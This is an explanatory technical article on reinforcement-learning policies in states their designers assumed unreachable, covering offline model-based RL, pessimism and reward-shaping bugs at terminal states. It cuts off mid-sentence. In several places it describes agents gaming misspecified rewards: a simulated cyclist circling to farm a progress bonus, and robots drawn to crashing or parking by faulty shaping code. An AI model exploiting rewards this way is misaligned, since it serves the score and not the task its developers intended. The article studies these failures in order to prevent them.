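# Safety of learned policies that depend on states assumed unreachable

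## What it means to assume that a state is unreachable

A learned policy is a rule, found by training, that picks an action in each situation a system can meet. Such policies steer robots, play games and run the language-model agents that write code and operate computers. Developers commonly assume that certain situations will never arise. They may assume that a robot cannot get past a fence, that an opponent will not play a certain way or, as in several evaluations of 2026, that a test machine has no internet access. They then train and test the policy without those situations, so good results show only that it works in the situations it met. If the assumption is false, the policy may do something harmless or something terrible, and developers cannot tell which from those results.

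### States, policies and return

Suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels across a raised floor with a ledge on one side. Its *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next and what the robot should do. This includes its position, its load, the parcels still waiting, and whether the fence along the ledge is standing. For a language-model agent, the state would include the conversation so far, the files on the machine and the network settings. At each step the policy picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, and a number called the *reward* scores the step. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action.

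As Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard scheme, an *episode* runs from a starting state until the system enters a *terminal state*, where the interaction ends. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. Because chance plays a part, training aims at the *expected return*, the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. That probability is a product (leaving out chance in the rewards themselves):

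P(episode) = p₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here p₀ gives the chance of each starting state, π is the policy's chance of choosing each action, and p stands for the dynamics.

A policy sometimes receives only an observation as input, and different states can produce the same observation. Murphy gives the example of a camera image with a door in it, which could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action. Similarly, a robot whose sensors cannot detect the fence receives the same input in the "fence up" and "fence down" states.

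### Reachable, given what?

A state is *reachable* if it has a nonzero probability of occurring under specified starting states, dynamics and policies. An episode is impossible if any factor in the product above is zero, so a state is unreachable when every sequence of steps leading to it includes a zero factor. It therefore makes little sense to call a state unreachable without saying where the zeros come from.

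Some assumptions of unreachability depend on the starting states. If every training episode begins with the robot inside a fence, and the fence holds, the robot can't reach the far side. But a technician who switches the robot on outside the fence starts it there. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cross-shaped grid with four training variants, each with its own background colour and starting point. The colour never changes within an episode, so however long an agent explores those four variants, it never enters a state with the white background used in the test.

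The dynamics can also make the probability of reaching a state zero. While the fence is sound, no action takes the robot from the edge of the floor to the air beyond it. Rust can make that transition possible without any change to the policy. The policy can also make the probability zero, for example if the fence has a gap but the robot's usual route never passes it.

The last source is the other agents' policies, which enter the product alongside the robot's own. A forklift driver who never pushes the robot is therefore part of the reason the far side has probability zero. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove how much can depend on the other agents' policies. They study imitation learning, in which a policy learns by copying recorded demonstrations, in games with several players. Their demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could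 gain by changing strategy alone. A copy that exactly reproduces the demonstrators' frequencies of states and actions must agree with them in every state their joint policy visits, but it may differ from them in all other states.

Bergerault and colleagues describe a game, adapted from earlier work, in which one player can exploit this freedom. The player departs from the demonstrated play, steers the game into a state that the demonstrations never contained, and collects a high reward there because of how the copied policy acts. The gain is proportional to the effective length of the game, which puts it within a constant factor of the largest gain that any policy could allow. If the demonstrations had covered every state, exact copying would have left the player nothing to gain. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) similarly concludes that when agents are strategic, a learner needs some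 estimate of how the experts would have acted in situations they never encountered.

An *excluded state* is one that the designers assumed the system would never enter, whether or not they were right. This differs from an unreachable state, which is defined by probabilities rather than by anyone's beliefs. The *barrier* is whatever the designers rely on to keep the system out of an excluded state. It can be physics, the policy's own behavior, another agent, software or a line of configuration.

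### States no policy can reach, and states this policy misses

Saying that a robot never enters a state can mean that no policy could take it there, or only that its current policy does not. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) makes this distinction exact for tasks with a fixed number of steps. In a graph of such a task, each node is a state paired with a time, and an arrow links one node to another at the next step if some action has some chance of causing that transition. The arrows depend only on the dynamics, and each policy keeps only those that its actions can follow. If no arrow enters a node later than the first step, no policy can reach that node. If arrows do enter it, but every state one step earlier also offers an action with no chance of leading there, at least one policy misses the node, though others may well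 reach it.

A policy that gives every action some probability rules out no transitions, so it can reach any state that another policy can reach. *MF-OML* (2024), a paper on games with very large populations, uses this fact to define a state as unreachable at a given time if a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random has probability zero of being there. Running a random policy for a week is a poor substitute for this definition, which concerns exact probabilities. For example, a state that takes twenty particular choices in a row, out of ten options each time, has probability 10⁻²⁰ under random play. It is reachable by the definition, but the run will almost certainly miss it.

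The distinction matters most when the policy or the task changes. If the robot avoids the gap in the fence only because of its current policy, then retraining, a little random exploration or a new delivery address may be enough to take it there. If no action leads through the fence, the robot stays inside under any policy, as long as the fence behaves as described. The second argument is much stronger, but it depends entirely on the description of the dynamics and the starting states.

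### Why expected return cannot separate two such policies

Expected return is what training optimises and what most tests report. Mifrani and Noll write it as a sum with one term for each time, state and action, plus a similar term for the state at the end:

expected return = Σ xₜ(s, a) × Rₜ(s, a)

Here xₜ(s, a) is the probability that at time t the system is in state s and the policy takes action a, and Rₜ(s, a) is the reward for doing so. If the policy never reaches s, xₜ(s, a) is zero for every action, so the terms for s are zero whatever the rewards are.

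Changing a policy only in a state s that it reaches with probability zero leaves its expected return exactly the same. The old and new policies act identically until the first arrival in s, so that arrival has probability zero under both, and they visit every other state equally often. Running more episodes or measuring the return more carefully will not distinguish them.

Mifrani and Noll treat policies as equivalent if they differ only in what they do at states they cannot reach. Wherever a policy cannot reach a state at a given time, they set its choice there to action number 1, and they note in a reply to a reviewer that any other fixed action would have served as well. This does no harm for their purpose, finding optimal policies by linear programming. But if the state is the open edge of a floor and action number 1 is "drive forward", a robot that reaches the edge despite the assumption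 will drive off it.

They also give a formula that recovers a policy from its frequencies. The probability of choosing a in s is x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all the actions available in s. For an unreachable state, the formula gives 0/0, so even knowing everything a policy does in training doesn't determine what it would do in that state. In practice, a neural network will still produce an action there, which depends on how it generalizes the values and behaviour it learned in other states.

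Even an enormous penalty for driving off the ledge would not change the expected return, because it is multiplied by the probability of reaching that state, which is assumed to be zero. *MF-OML* shows more generally that, in its population games, changing both the rewards and the transitions at unreachable states yields an equivalent game.

For open-ended tasks with discounting, the corresponding tool is the performance difference lemma, a standard result that *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. Under this lemma, the difference in return between a new policy and an old one equals 1/(1 − γ) times an average, over the states the new policy visits, of how much one step of the new policy improves on the old policy's value. Each state is weighted by how often the new policy visits it, so states it never visits have no weight and states it rarely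 visits have very little. The second case is more common, since real fences sometimes fail.

### Entry rate and conditional failure rate

Once entry is possible, two numbers describe the danger. The *entry rate* is the probability that a run enters the excluded state. The *conditional failure rate* is the probability that the policy acts unsafely once it is there. Their product is the rate of harm:

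rate of harm through an excluded state = entry rate × conditional failure rate

This is the definition of conditional probability, so it doesn't require entry and failure to be independent. However, the entry rate and the conditional failure rate must describe the same conditions. A robot may reach the open edge slowly and empty or fast and fully loaded, and the conditional failure rate is an average over the arrivals that actually happen. The entry rate depends on the policy as well as the barrier, because a policy that repeatedly bumps the robot into the fence will bring the fence down sooner.

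Suppose a fence closes off the ledge throughout training, and two policies deliver parcels equally well and earn the same training return. In use, the fence fails in 1 of every 10,000 episodes, and whenever it fails, the robot's route takes it to the open edge. At the edge, the first policy acts unsafely and falls 90% of the time, while the second does so 1% of the time. Over a million episodes, the robot reaches the open edge about 100 times, and it falls about 90 times under the first policy and about once under the second.

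| Fence | Entries per million episodes | Falls, first policy | Falls, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails in 1 of 10,000 episodes | about 100 | about 90 | about 1 |
| Absent | 1,000,000 | about 900,000 | about 10,000 |

Training shows only the top row. The bottom row is included because a barrier can be missing for reasons other than random failure. Someone may take the fence down for repairs or send the robot to a building that never had one. The entry rate then rises to 1, and safety depends entirely on the conditional failure rate, which nobody had a reason to measure.

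Average return barely reflects the difference between the policies, even after the fence begins to fail. If a normal episode has a return of 10 and a fall reduces it by 100, the first policy scores lower by about 0.009 per episode, less than a thousandth of the total. A test of 1,000 episodes has roughly a 90% chance of containing no entries. The count of 100 entries also doesn't show their timing. If a broken fence stays broken until someone notices, most of them could occur in a single afternoon.

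### How this differs from ordinary distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is the machine-learning term for situations occurring with different frequencies in use than in training. Strictly speaking, it covers a state whose probability goes from zero to 1 in 10,000, and many of the same remedies apply. But test states can also be unreachable in training without a distribution shift. Weltevrede and colleagues draw their training and test variants from the same distribution, so by the usual definition there is no shift between them, yet no training episode could have entered any of the states in an unreachable test variant.

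The larger difference from ordinary distribution shift is that someone relied on the state's absence. A delivery robot that meets more fog than its training data contained has undergone a shift, but nobody designed it on the assumption that the air would be clear. An engineer who trusts a fence to keep the robot away from a ledge leaves off the edge sensor, writes reward code with no case for a fall, and schedules no trial at the open ledge. When the fence is gone, the robot has none of these protections, because the engineer relied on the fence in omitting each of them.

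Often nobody writes the assumption down, because training doesn't require it. A neural network produces an action for any input of the right shape, and its training run finishes whether or not anyone has listed the excluded states. Some older planning methods do require the assumption to be explicit. *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2023) extends Tumato, a planner that searches for a policy with a safe action for every valid state. In its example, a robot moves on a five-by-five grid whose outer cells are unsafe, perhaps because they border a staircase, and any move may drift to one side. Many cells have no safe action, so the planner returns no policy until the developer adds explicit assumptions that remove those cells from the set of valid states. Vermaelen and Holvoet acknowledge that an outside force could still push a robot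 into an unsafe state, but the developer has a list of the excluded cells.

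## How training leaves behaviour in unvisited states unchecked

Reinforcement learning improves a policy through many small updates, each based only on states that came up in training. The policy's behaviour in other states is a by-product of these updates. In algorithms that also estimate how valuable each state is, wrong estimates for unvisited states can worsen the policy's behaviour in states it visits often.

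### What a policy update leaves out

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises expected return. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, expressed that direction as a sum over states:

∇J = Σₛ d(s) × Σₐ ∇π(a | s) × Q(s, a)

Here J is the expected return and d(s) measures how often the current policy visits s. ∇π(a | s) gives the effect of each parameter on the probability of action a in s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards. If d(s) is zero, s contributes nothing to this sum or to J. Training programs estimate the sum from sampled episodes, so a state that the policy visits once in a million steps is also missing from most updates.

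If the policy were a table with a separate row for each state, training would never change the row for an unvisited state. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so training on visited states also changes what it does in unvisited ones. Suppose the warehouse robot drives forward with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w × (path reading) + v × (ledge reading). During training, the path reading is 1 because the path ahead is clear, and the ledge reading is always 0. Driving forward delivers parcels, so training raises w from 0 to 3 and the probability of driving forward from 50% to 95%.

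The weight v never changes in training, because every update to it is multiplied by the ledge reading, which is always 0. If v started at a random value of 0.1, it is still 0.1. At the open edge, the ledge sensor correctly reads 1, but the robot has learned nothing about what that signal means. With a path reading of 1.2, z is 3.7 and the robot drives forward with probability 98%.

These side effects can be large. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied networks that estimate the value of each action, including a standard one that plays Atari games. A handful of updates changed the top-rated action in a large fraction of states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) analyses how an update on a small batch of states changes the network's outputs for other states. A later batch can undo a bad change in a state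 that the policy visits regularly, but an unvisited state gets no such correction, so the action there may depend on exactly when the developer stopped training.

### Values that serve as targets without being corrected

Up to this point the neglect runs one way: visited states affect unvisited ones. The reverse becomes possible when an algorithm trains a second network to estimate Q(s, a). For a recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, it applies the *Bellman update*:

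Q(s, a) ← r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

The update moves the estimate for s towards the *target* on the right, which contains the current estimate for s′. Updating one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*. It works as long as s′ is also the start of another recorded step, so that its own estimate gets corrected too. It also works if s′ is a terminal state, because no reward can follow and the target is then just r. But *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) stresses that if the recording is merely cut short at s′, the task continues, so the target keeps its bootstrapped term.

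The danger is greatest in *offline* reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour because further trial and error would be expensive or unsafe. The policy may favour an action at s′ that was never tried there, and the record contains nothing to correct that action's estimated value. *Model-based* methods try to fill this gap by learning a model of the dynamics from the record and running the policy inside it, starting from recorded states. The policy can try any action in these simulated episodes, or *rollouts*, but small errors in the model build up with every step, so developers usually keep the rollouts short.

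Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that cutting rollouts short creates a new group of states that training leaves unchecked. For k-step rollouts from a given set of starting states, with deterministic dynamics, a state is *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it at step k but no policy can reach it earlier. (With random dynamics, "cannot reach" becomes "reaches with probability below some small ε".) The rollout ends on arrival, so the policy never acts from that state. The state appears in the training data as the next state s′ but never as the current state s, so its value is used in update targets, but no update ever corrects it.

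The state may be ordinary in the real task, where an episode would continue through it. Only the starting states and step limit of the training procedure prevent the policy from ever acting from it.

### A chain of four states

Suppose the robot can stand at A, B, C or D, where D is the open edge. Each rollout starts at A and lasts at most three steps. At A, B and C the robot can stop, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or advance to the next position, which gives a reward of 0. At D every action leads to a fall, which gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to stop at A.

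A rollout that keeps advancing visits A, B and C and ends on arrival at D, so D is edge-of-reach. The data contain no record of what happens there. Suppose the network's untrained estimates for the four actions available at D are −6, −1, 2 and 5. They average zero, so the network has no general bias towards optimism. But maximisation turns these scattered errors into an overestimate, because the policy picks the action with the highest estimate and the target for C therefore uses 5.

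The updates then spread the error to earlier states. Advancing from C gets the value 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which exceeds the 1 for stopping. Advancing from B gets 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, and advancing from A gets about 3.65.

| Position | Value of stopping | Learned value of advancing | Real return from advancing to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.65 | −7.29 |
| B | 1 | 4.05 | −8.10 |
| C | 1 | 4.50 | −9.00 |

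The trained robot drives from A straight to the edge, although A, B and C all appear in its data and every recorded reward is correct. Sims and colleagues prove that an error of ε at the edge-of-reach state, reached at step k, adds γᵏ⁻ᵗ × ε to the error in the estimate at step t. Here ε is 15, the gap between 5 and −10, and the error at A is still 10.9.

A fourth step in the rollout would have fixed this, since one action at D would have returned −10. A lower estimate at D would also have avoided the harm. If the highest estimate there had been 1, advancing from C would have been worth 0.9 and the robot would have stopped. But real tasks can have thousands of edge-of-reach states, and a large enough overestimate at any one of them can mislead the policy.

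The example also holds the guess at D fixed, but in a real network C and D share weights, so raising the value at C tends to raise the guess at D. If the guess at D is always 1.2 times the value at C, each update multiplies the value at C by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and a hundred updates multiply it by about 2,200.

### When the model of the world becomes exact

Before 2024, researchers generally blamed the failures of offline model-based methods on errors in the learned dynamics. They usually trained several models and subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the models' predictions disagreed. Sims and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and changing nothing else, which should have raised scores if model error were the whole problem.

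Sims and colleagues used D4RL, a standard set of recordings from simulated robots, on which a score of about 100 corresponds to an expert policy. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" ones from its whole training history, and "medium-expert" ones from a partly trained policy and an expert. MOBILE was the leading penalty-based method at the time. With exact dynamics there is no disagreement between models, so the penalty in every method of this type falls to zero and they all reduce to the same algorithm. RAVL is the fix Sims and colleagues propose.

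| Robot and recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Halfcheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
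| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

With a perfect model, five of the nine scores fall below 20. Performance clearly gets much worse on most of the benchmark, but the abstract's claim that existing methods "completely fail" is too strong for the halfcheetah, where two scores barely change.

The size of the value estimates is also evidence against model error. With a learned model and no penalty, the estimates grew past 10¹⁰, while the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10 per step and close to the true rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards below 10 cannot add up to more than 1,000, so the excess must have come from bootstrapping.

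To trace the cause, Sims and colleagues built a small world in which a point moves around a plane, with full episodes of 30 steps and rollouts cut to 10. Performance rose for about 25 passes of training. The policy then began to move towards places it had never tried, where the value estimates happened to be too high, and after about 160 passes it was reaching edge-of-reach states. From then on the value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy moved to an arbitrary spot at the edge regardless of the reward. When they inserted correct values at edge-of-reach states only, which affected 0.4% of the states in training, the policy learned the task. This is strong evidence that wrong values at those states caused the failure, at least in this small world.

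Nobody has the correct values in a real task, so RAVL (*Reach-Aware Value Learning*) uses disagreement to find the places where they are missing. It trains a group of value networks, ten in almost all the benchmark runs, and puts the lowest of their estimates into the target:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ × minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

The networks' estimates tend to agree in states covered by the data and differ widely elsewhere. In the four-state chain, four networks might value D at 5, 1, −3 and −8. Using the lowest estimate, −8, makes the value of advancing from C −7.2, so the robot stops. Choosing the lowest estimate of an uncertain quantity is a form of *pessimism*, and it works here even though the estimate is wrong.

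With learned models, RAVL roughly matched MOBILE, though it scored lower on some datasets (90.6 against 106.6 for hopper, medium). Sims and colleagues argue that the older penalties had been suppressing edge-of-reach errors by accident, since disagreement between models is also greatest far from the recorded data. They report a moderate correlation, from 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets, between one such penalty and the spread of RAVL's network outputs, so this explains part of the older methods' success but perhaps not all of it. They note that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks. Where models are poor, model errors and edge-of-reach errors would occur together.

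### Longer rollouts

If short rollouts are the problem, another option is to lengthen them. For a rollout of H steps, the target consists of H imagined rewards plus a bootstrapped value multiplied by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, this multiplier is 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and less than 1% after 512. Ni and colleagues extend Sims and colleagues' analysis to longer rollouts. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, drops the pessimistic penalty and continues each rollout until the disagreement between models exceeds a set threshold. At its highest setting, the threshold is the largest disagreement found in the recorded data, and rollouts often last between 64 and 512 steps.

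Across 12 D4RL datasets, the generous setting gave an average score of 80.1. Progressively stricter thresholds, which cut the rollouts off earlier, lowered the average to 69.6, 45.1 and 22.5. In the runs that collapsed, the value estimates were far above the returns the policy earned, as the edge-of-reach account predicts.

But pessimism was still needed even with long rollouts. NEUBAY did well when the recordings were poor or varied, but it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage. On one of these (hopper, medium), restoring a penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which short rollouts accumulate errors from bootstrapping and long ones accumulate errors from the model.

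It is also unsafe to drop the bootstrapped term and judge a policy by its first H rewards. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a chain slightly longer than H in which this changes the optimal policy to one that collects quick rewards. In the robot's chain, this shortcut would leave out the outcome at D, whether it was a reward of 10 or a penalty of 10.

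### When pessimism keeps a policy inside its data

RAVL's repair suggests that whether a policy seeks or avoids states missing from its data depends on how the algorithm values them. The policy can be drawn to these states if their estimated values are allowed to be high, but it avoids them if the algorithm makes the estimates low. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that this avoidance can be strong enough to produce good behaviour from the wrong reward.

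"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms, replacing the true rewards with their negatives, zeros or random numbers. On several datasets the resulting policies still performed well. A simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, stayed upright longer than it had under the policies that produced the training data, although none of the false rewards favoured staying upright.

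A pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to any path that leaves the data. If the recorded reward is zero everywhere, nothing else distinguishes one action from another, so the policy learns to take actions that keep it inside the data many steps ahead. Li and colleagues call this a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising whatever reward the data contains while never leaving the states and actions that the data covers.

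Whether this gives good behaviour depends on what the data covers. The theorem on performance needs three conditions, besides some technical ones:

- The data includes every state and action that the best policy would visit.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough, and the dataset large enough, that leaving the data looks worse than staying.
- The data has a *positive bias*, meaning that any policy that stays inside it and does well on the false reward also does nearly as well as the best policy on the true one.

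Positive bias often comes from how people record data. A hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so the long recordings are mostly the good ones. A policy that aims to stay inside the data for a long time has to imitate or improve on those. Recordings of an optimal policy are an extreme case, because following that policy is the only way to stay inside the data.

If the goal is only safety, the requirements on the data are weaker. The data must contain only safe states, and at least one safe policy must be able to stay within those states indefinitely. The people or policies that recorded the data need not have behaved safely, because developers can delete the unsafe states afterwards. Li and colleagues tried this on a safety benchmark by removing every step that carried a safety cost and then running two ordinary offline algorithms. The resulting policies had low safety costs on most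 tasks, comparable with those of the best specialised methods. The exceptions were the "circle" tasks, where the specialised methods also did poorly.

The effect also disappeared where the theory predicts it should. The mixed hopper and walker2d recordings cover many different behaviours, and policies trained on them with false rewards generally did worse than those trained with true ones. All halfcheetah recordings last exactly 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality, and policies trained with false rewards usually did no better than copying the data. The results also depended on the algorithm. CQL, a popular method, failed almost completely with false rewards on walker2d.

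Later work has treated the result as a property of datasets to check for. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses Li and colleagues' three false rewards to screen out datasets on which the reward hardly matters. In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), a controller trained from patients' preferences got significantly worse only when all of its reward labels were wrong. The paper suggests that pessimism may be the reason but does not isolate its effect. Errors in reward code can still cause harm, since online training lacks this protection and a dataset may have no positive bias, or a harmful one.

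Even when pessimism works, it can make a policy avoid good options that are missing from its training data. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time and accounts for all the data, while the second never appears. A sufficiently pessimistic policy always plays the first machine, even if the second pays far more. By the same logic, a pessimistic warehouse robot would avoid a new aisle as firmly as an open ledge, even if the aisle were safe.

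The safety guarantee of Li and colleagues also limits only the part of the entry rate that comes from the policy's own choices, meaning departures it could have avoided under the dynamics that produced the data. If the fence was sound in every recording and then collapses under the robot's weight, the robot is outside its data whatever it learned to prefer. Every action there has a low estimated value, and which one ranks highest is again a side effect of training on other states. Deleting unsafe states from the data can make this worse, because it also deletes any examples of getting back to safety. A developer who wants a low conditional failure rate has to supply such examples by training on those states directly.

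## Checking reward-shaping code for states it assumes cannot occur

In the four-state chain, the robot drove to the edge even though every recorded reward was correct, because training had never checked the edge's value. A mistake in the reward code can have the same result even when training checks every value, by making an excluded state the most rewarding place to end an episode. Such mistakes often come from *reward shaping*, adding extra reward to speed up learning.

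A robot rewarded only for completing a delivery may wander for thousands of episodes before it earns anything. A developer can add a bonus for getting closer to the goal, but the policy may then learn to collect the bonus instead of making the delivery. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal. The cyclist learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus repeatedly.

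### Extra reward that cancels out

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of extra reward avoids this problem. The developer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is usually higher nearer the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A step that raises the potential generally earns a bonus, and a step back down costs about as much. Over an episode of N steps, with the usual discounting, the extra rewards add up to

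[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_(N−1))]

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once added and once subtracted with the same discount. The sum therefore *telescopes* to

total extra reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Only the terms for the first and last states remain, however many circles the robot drives in between. The term −Φ(s₀) cannot affect which policy is best, because the policy doesn't choose where an episode starts. In a task that never ends, the term containing γᴺ shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

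### What remains when an episode ends

When an episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the shaped return, and the policy influences which state s_N is. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this term can change which policy is best. He proposes setting the potential Φ to zero in whatever state an episode stops.

Suppose γ = 1 and the robot starts in a state with potential 0. A delivery at the goal has a true return of 5. Beside the goal is a hole in the floor, and falling into it ends the episode with a true return of −2. The potential is a closeness score of 10 at the goal and 9 at the hole. The programmer knows that terminal states need zero potential and writes code to set it to zero when an episode ends at the goal. The programmer doesn't do the same for the hole, because a fence surrounds it and the programmer believes no episode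 can end there.

| Where the code sets the potential to zero | Shaped return of a delivery | Shaped return of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 5 + 10 = 15 | −2 + 9 = 7 |
| At the goal only | 5 | −2 + 9 = 7 |
| At the goal and the hole | 5 | −2 |

The programmer's half-finished correction makes crashing the best policy. The correction is worse than none, because the uncorrected code happened to rank the two outcomes correctly. Setting the crash potential to zero restores the true returns of 5 and −2.

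The mistake has no effect as long as the fence holds during training. But if the simulated fence has a gap, any policy that happens to go through it earns more reward than one that delivers, so training on this reward will increase the entry rate.

Discounting can hide the problem. If γ = 0.99 and the discounted true returns are still 5 and −2, the leftover 9 is worth 8.1 after 10 steps and 3.3 after 100. A crash then scores higher than a delivery only if it happens within the first 25 steps, so a test on long routes would miss the mistake.

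Grześ's earlier remedy was to give no extra reward on the final step. This only moves the problem back one step, because the leftover term becomes γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_(N−1)), the discounted potential of the second-to-last state. Giving every terminal state the same non-zero potential would work when γ = 1. With γ below 1, a positive constant would favour short episodes and a negative one would favour long ones, so zero is the safe choice.

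Some developers keep non-zero terminal potentials on purpose. If only the goal gives a reward and all terminal potentials are zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, whether it ended one step away or a hundred. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, wanted shaping to give more guidance, so they trained two learners on the same experience. The first receives the shaped reward and chooses the actions. The second receives only the true reward, and they keep its policy. They prove that this policy converges to the true optimum if the algorithm can learn from actions another policy chose. A reviewer who finds a non-zero terminal potential should therefore check which policy the developer will deploy. Even with two learners, the first may keep heading for the crash throughout training.

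### An exact test for each ending

The telescoping sum also provides a test. In every episode that stops in a terminal state, the discounted total of the extra reward must equal −Φ(s₀), regardless of the steps taken before it. In the crash example, the total should be 0, but the faulty code gives 9 for a crash.

The reviewer can test the reward code before the policy ever crashes by listing every line of the environment's code that can end an episode, constructing a short artificial episode for each, and running the reward code on it. This matters most for excluded states, because training may never produce a real example.

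A wrong potential in the middle of an episode is much less serious, because the code adds it on arrival and subtracts it on departure, so the two terms cancel. It may slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. The review can therefore focus on places where the terms don't cancel.

### Terminal states and default branches

The crash error is typically in a default branch. The code returns zero if the robot is at the goal and the closeness score otherwise, so any ending the programmer forgot gets the closeness score. It is safer to check first whether the episode has ended for any reason, using the environment's own signal, and to return zero if it has.

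In the training curves, the average shaped return rises while the rate of successful deliveries falls. Episodes also get shorter if the agent can reach the crash sooner than the goal. Plotting the shaped return separately for each kind of ending reveals the fault, since crashes score 7 and deliveries score 5.

A high crash rate early in training is weaker evidence, because correct code can cause it too. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid through the only opening in a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with a reward of 0. The potential was the negative distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start, and they correctly set it to zero in the lava and at the goal.

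When the potential is negative, any step into a terminal state raises it to zero and earns a bonus. With straight-line distance as the measure, stepping into the lava from halfway to the goal earned about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the extra reward adds up to 1 whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never the best policy. But a policy that still acts almost at random gets the bonus for dying long before it has learned to reach the goal.

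The table gives their results for agents that could see a 7 × 7 area of the grid, with ten training runs in each row.

| Extra reward | Training episodes ending in lava, first 500,000 steps | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 76% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 53.3% | 61% |
| Potential from shortest path | 28.9% | 93% |
| Bonus for straight-line progress, no cost for moving back | 7.7% | 0% |

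Straight-line shaping more than doubled the early deaths. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase, although they treat the comparison as exploratory. With correct code, deaths should become rarer as the policy learns the true return of each ending, but a missing terminal case makes them more common. When training on a physical robot, even the early crashes cause real damage, and the theorem about the best policy does not rule them out.

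### Time limits

A time limit can end an episode in any state, including many the programmer did not expect to be final. Suppose the robot in the crash example waits beside the goal, where the potential is 9, until time runs out. Its true return is 0. If the code leaves the potential at 9, its shaped return is 9, more than the 5 for a delivery. The training curves would show episodes lengthening to the limit and the shaped return rising while deliveries stop. A map of final positions would show the robot parked next to the goal.

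Published advice differs on what potential to use when an episode ends at a time limit. Grześ requires zero potential wherever an episode stops, and Müller and Kudenko (2025) agree in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential at the limit. With their limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential. With the same γ and a limit of 50 steps, it could be 61%, and with γ = 1 it would be the full amount.

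Which rule is right depends on how the learning algorithm treats the limit. If the algorithm counts no reward after it, the episode has really ended and the potential must be zero. If the algorithm bootstraps from the last state, as it should when the task itself would continue, the code should keep the potential. The estimated value of that state under shaping is V(s′) − Φ(s′), where V is its value without shaping, and the update target is

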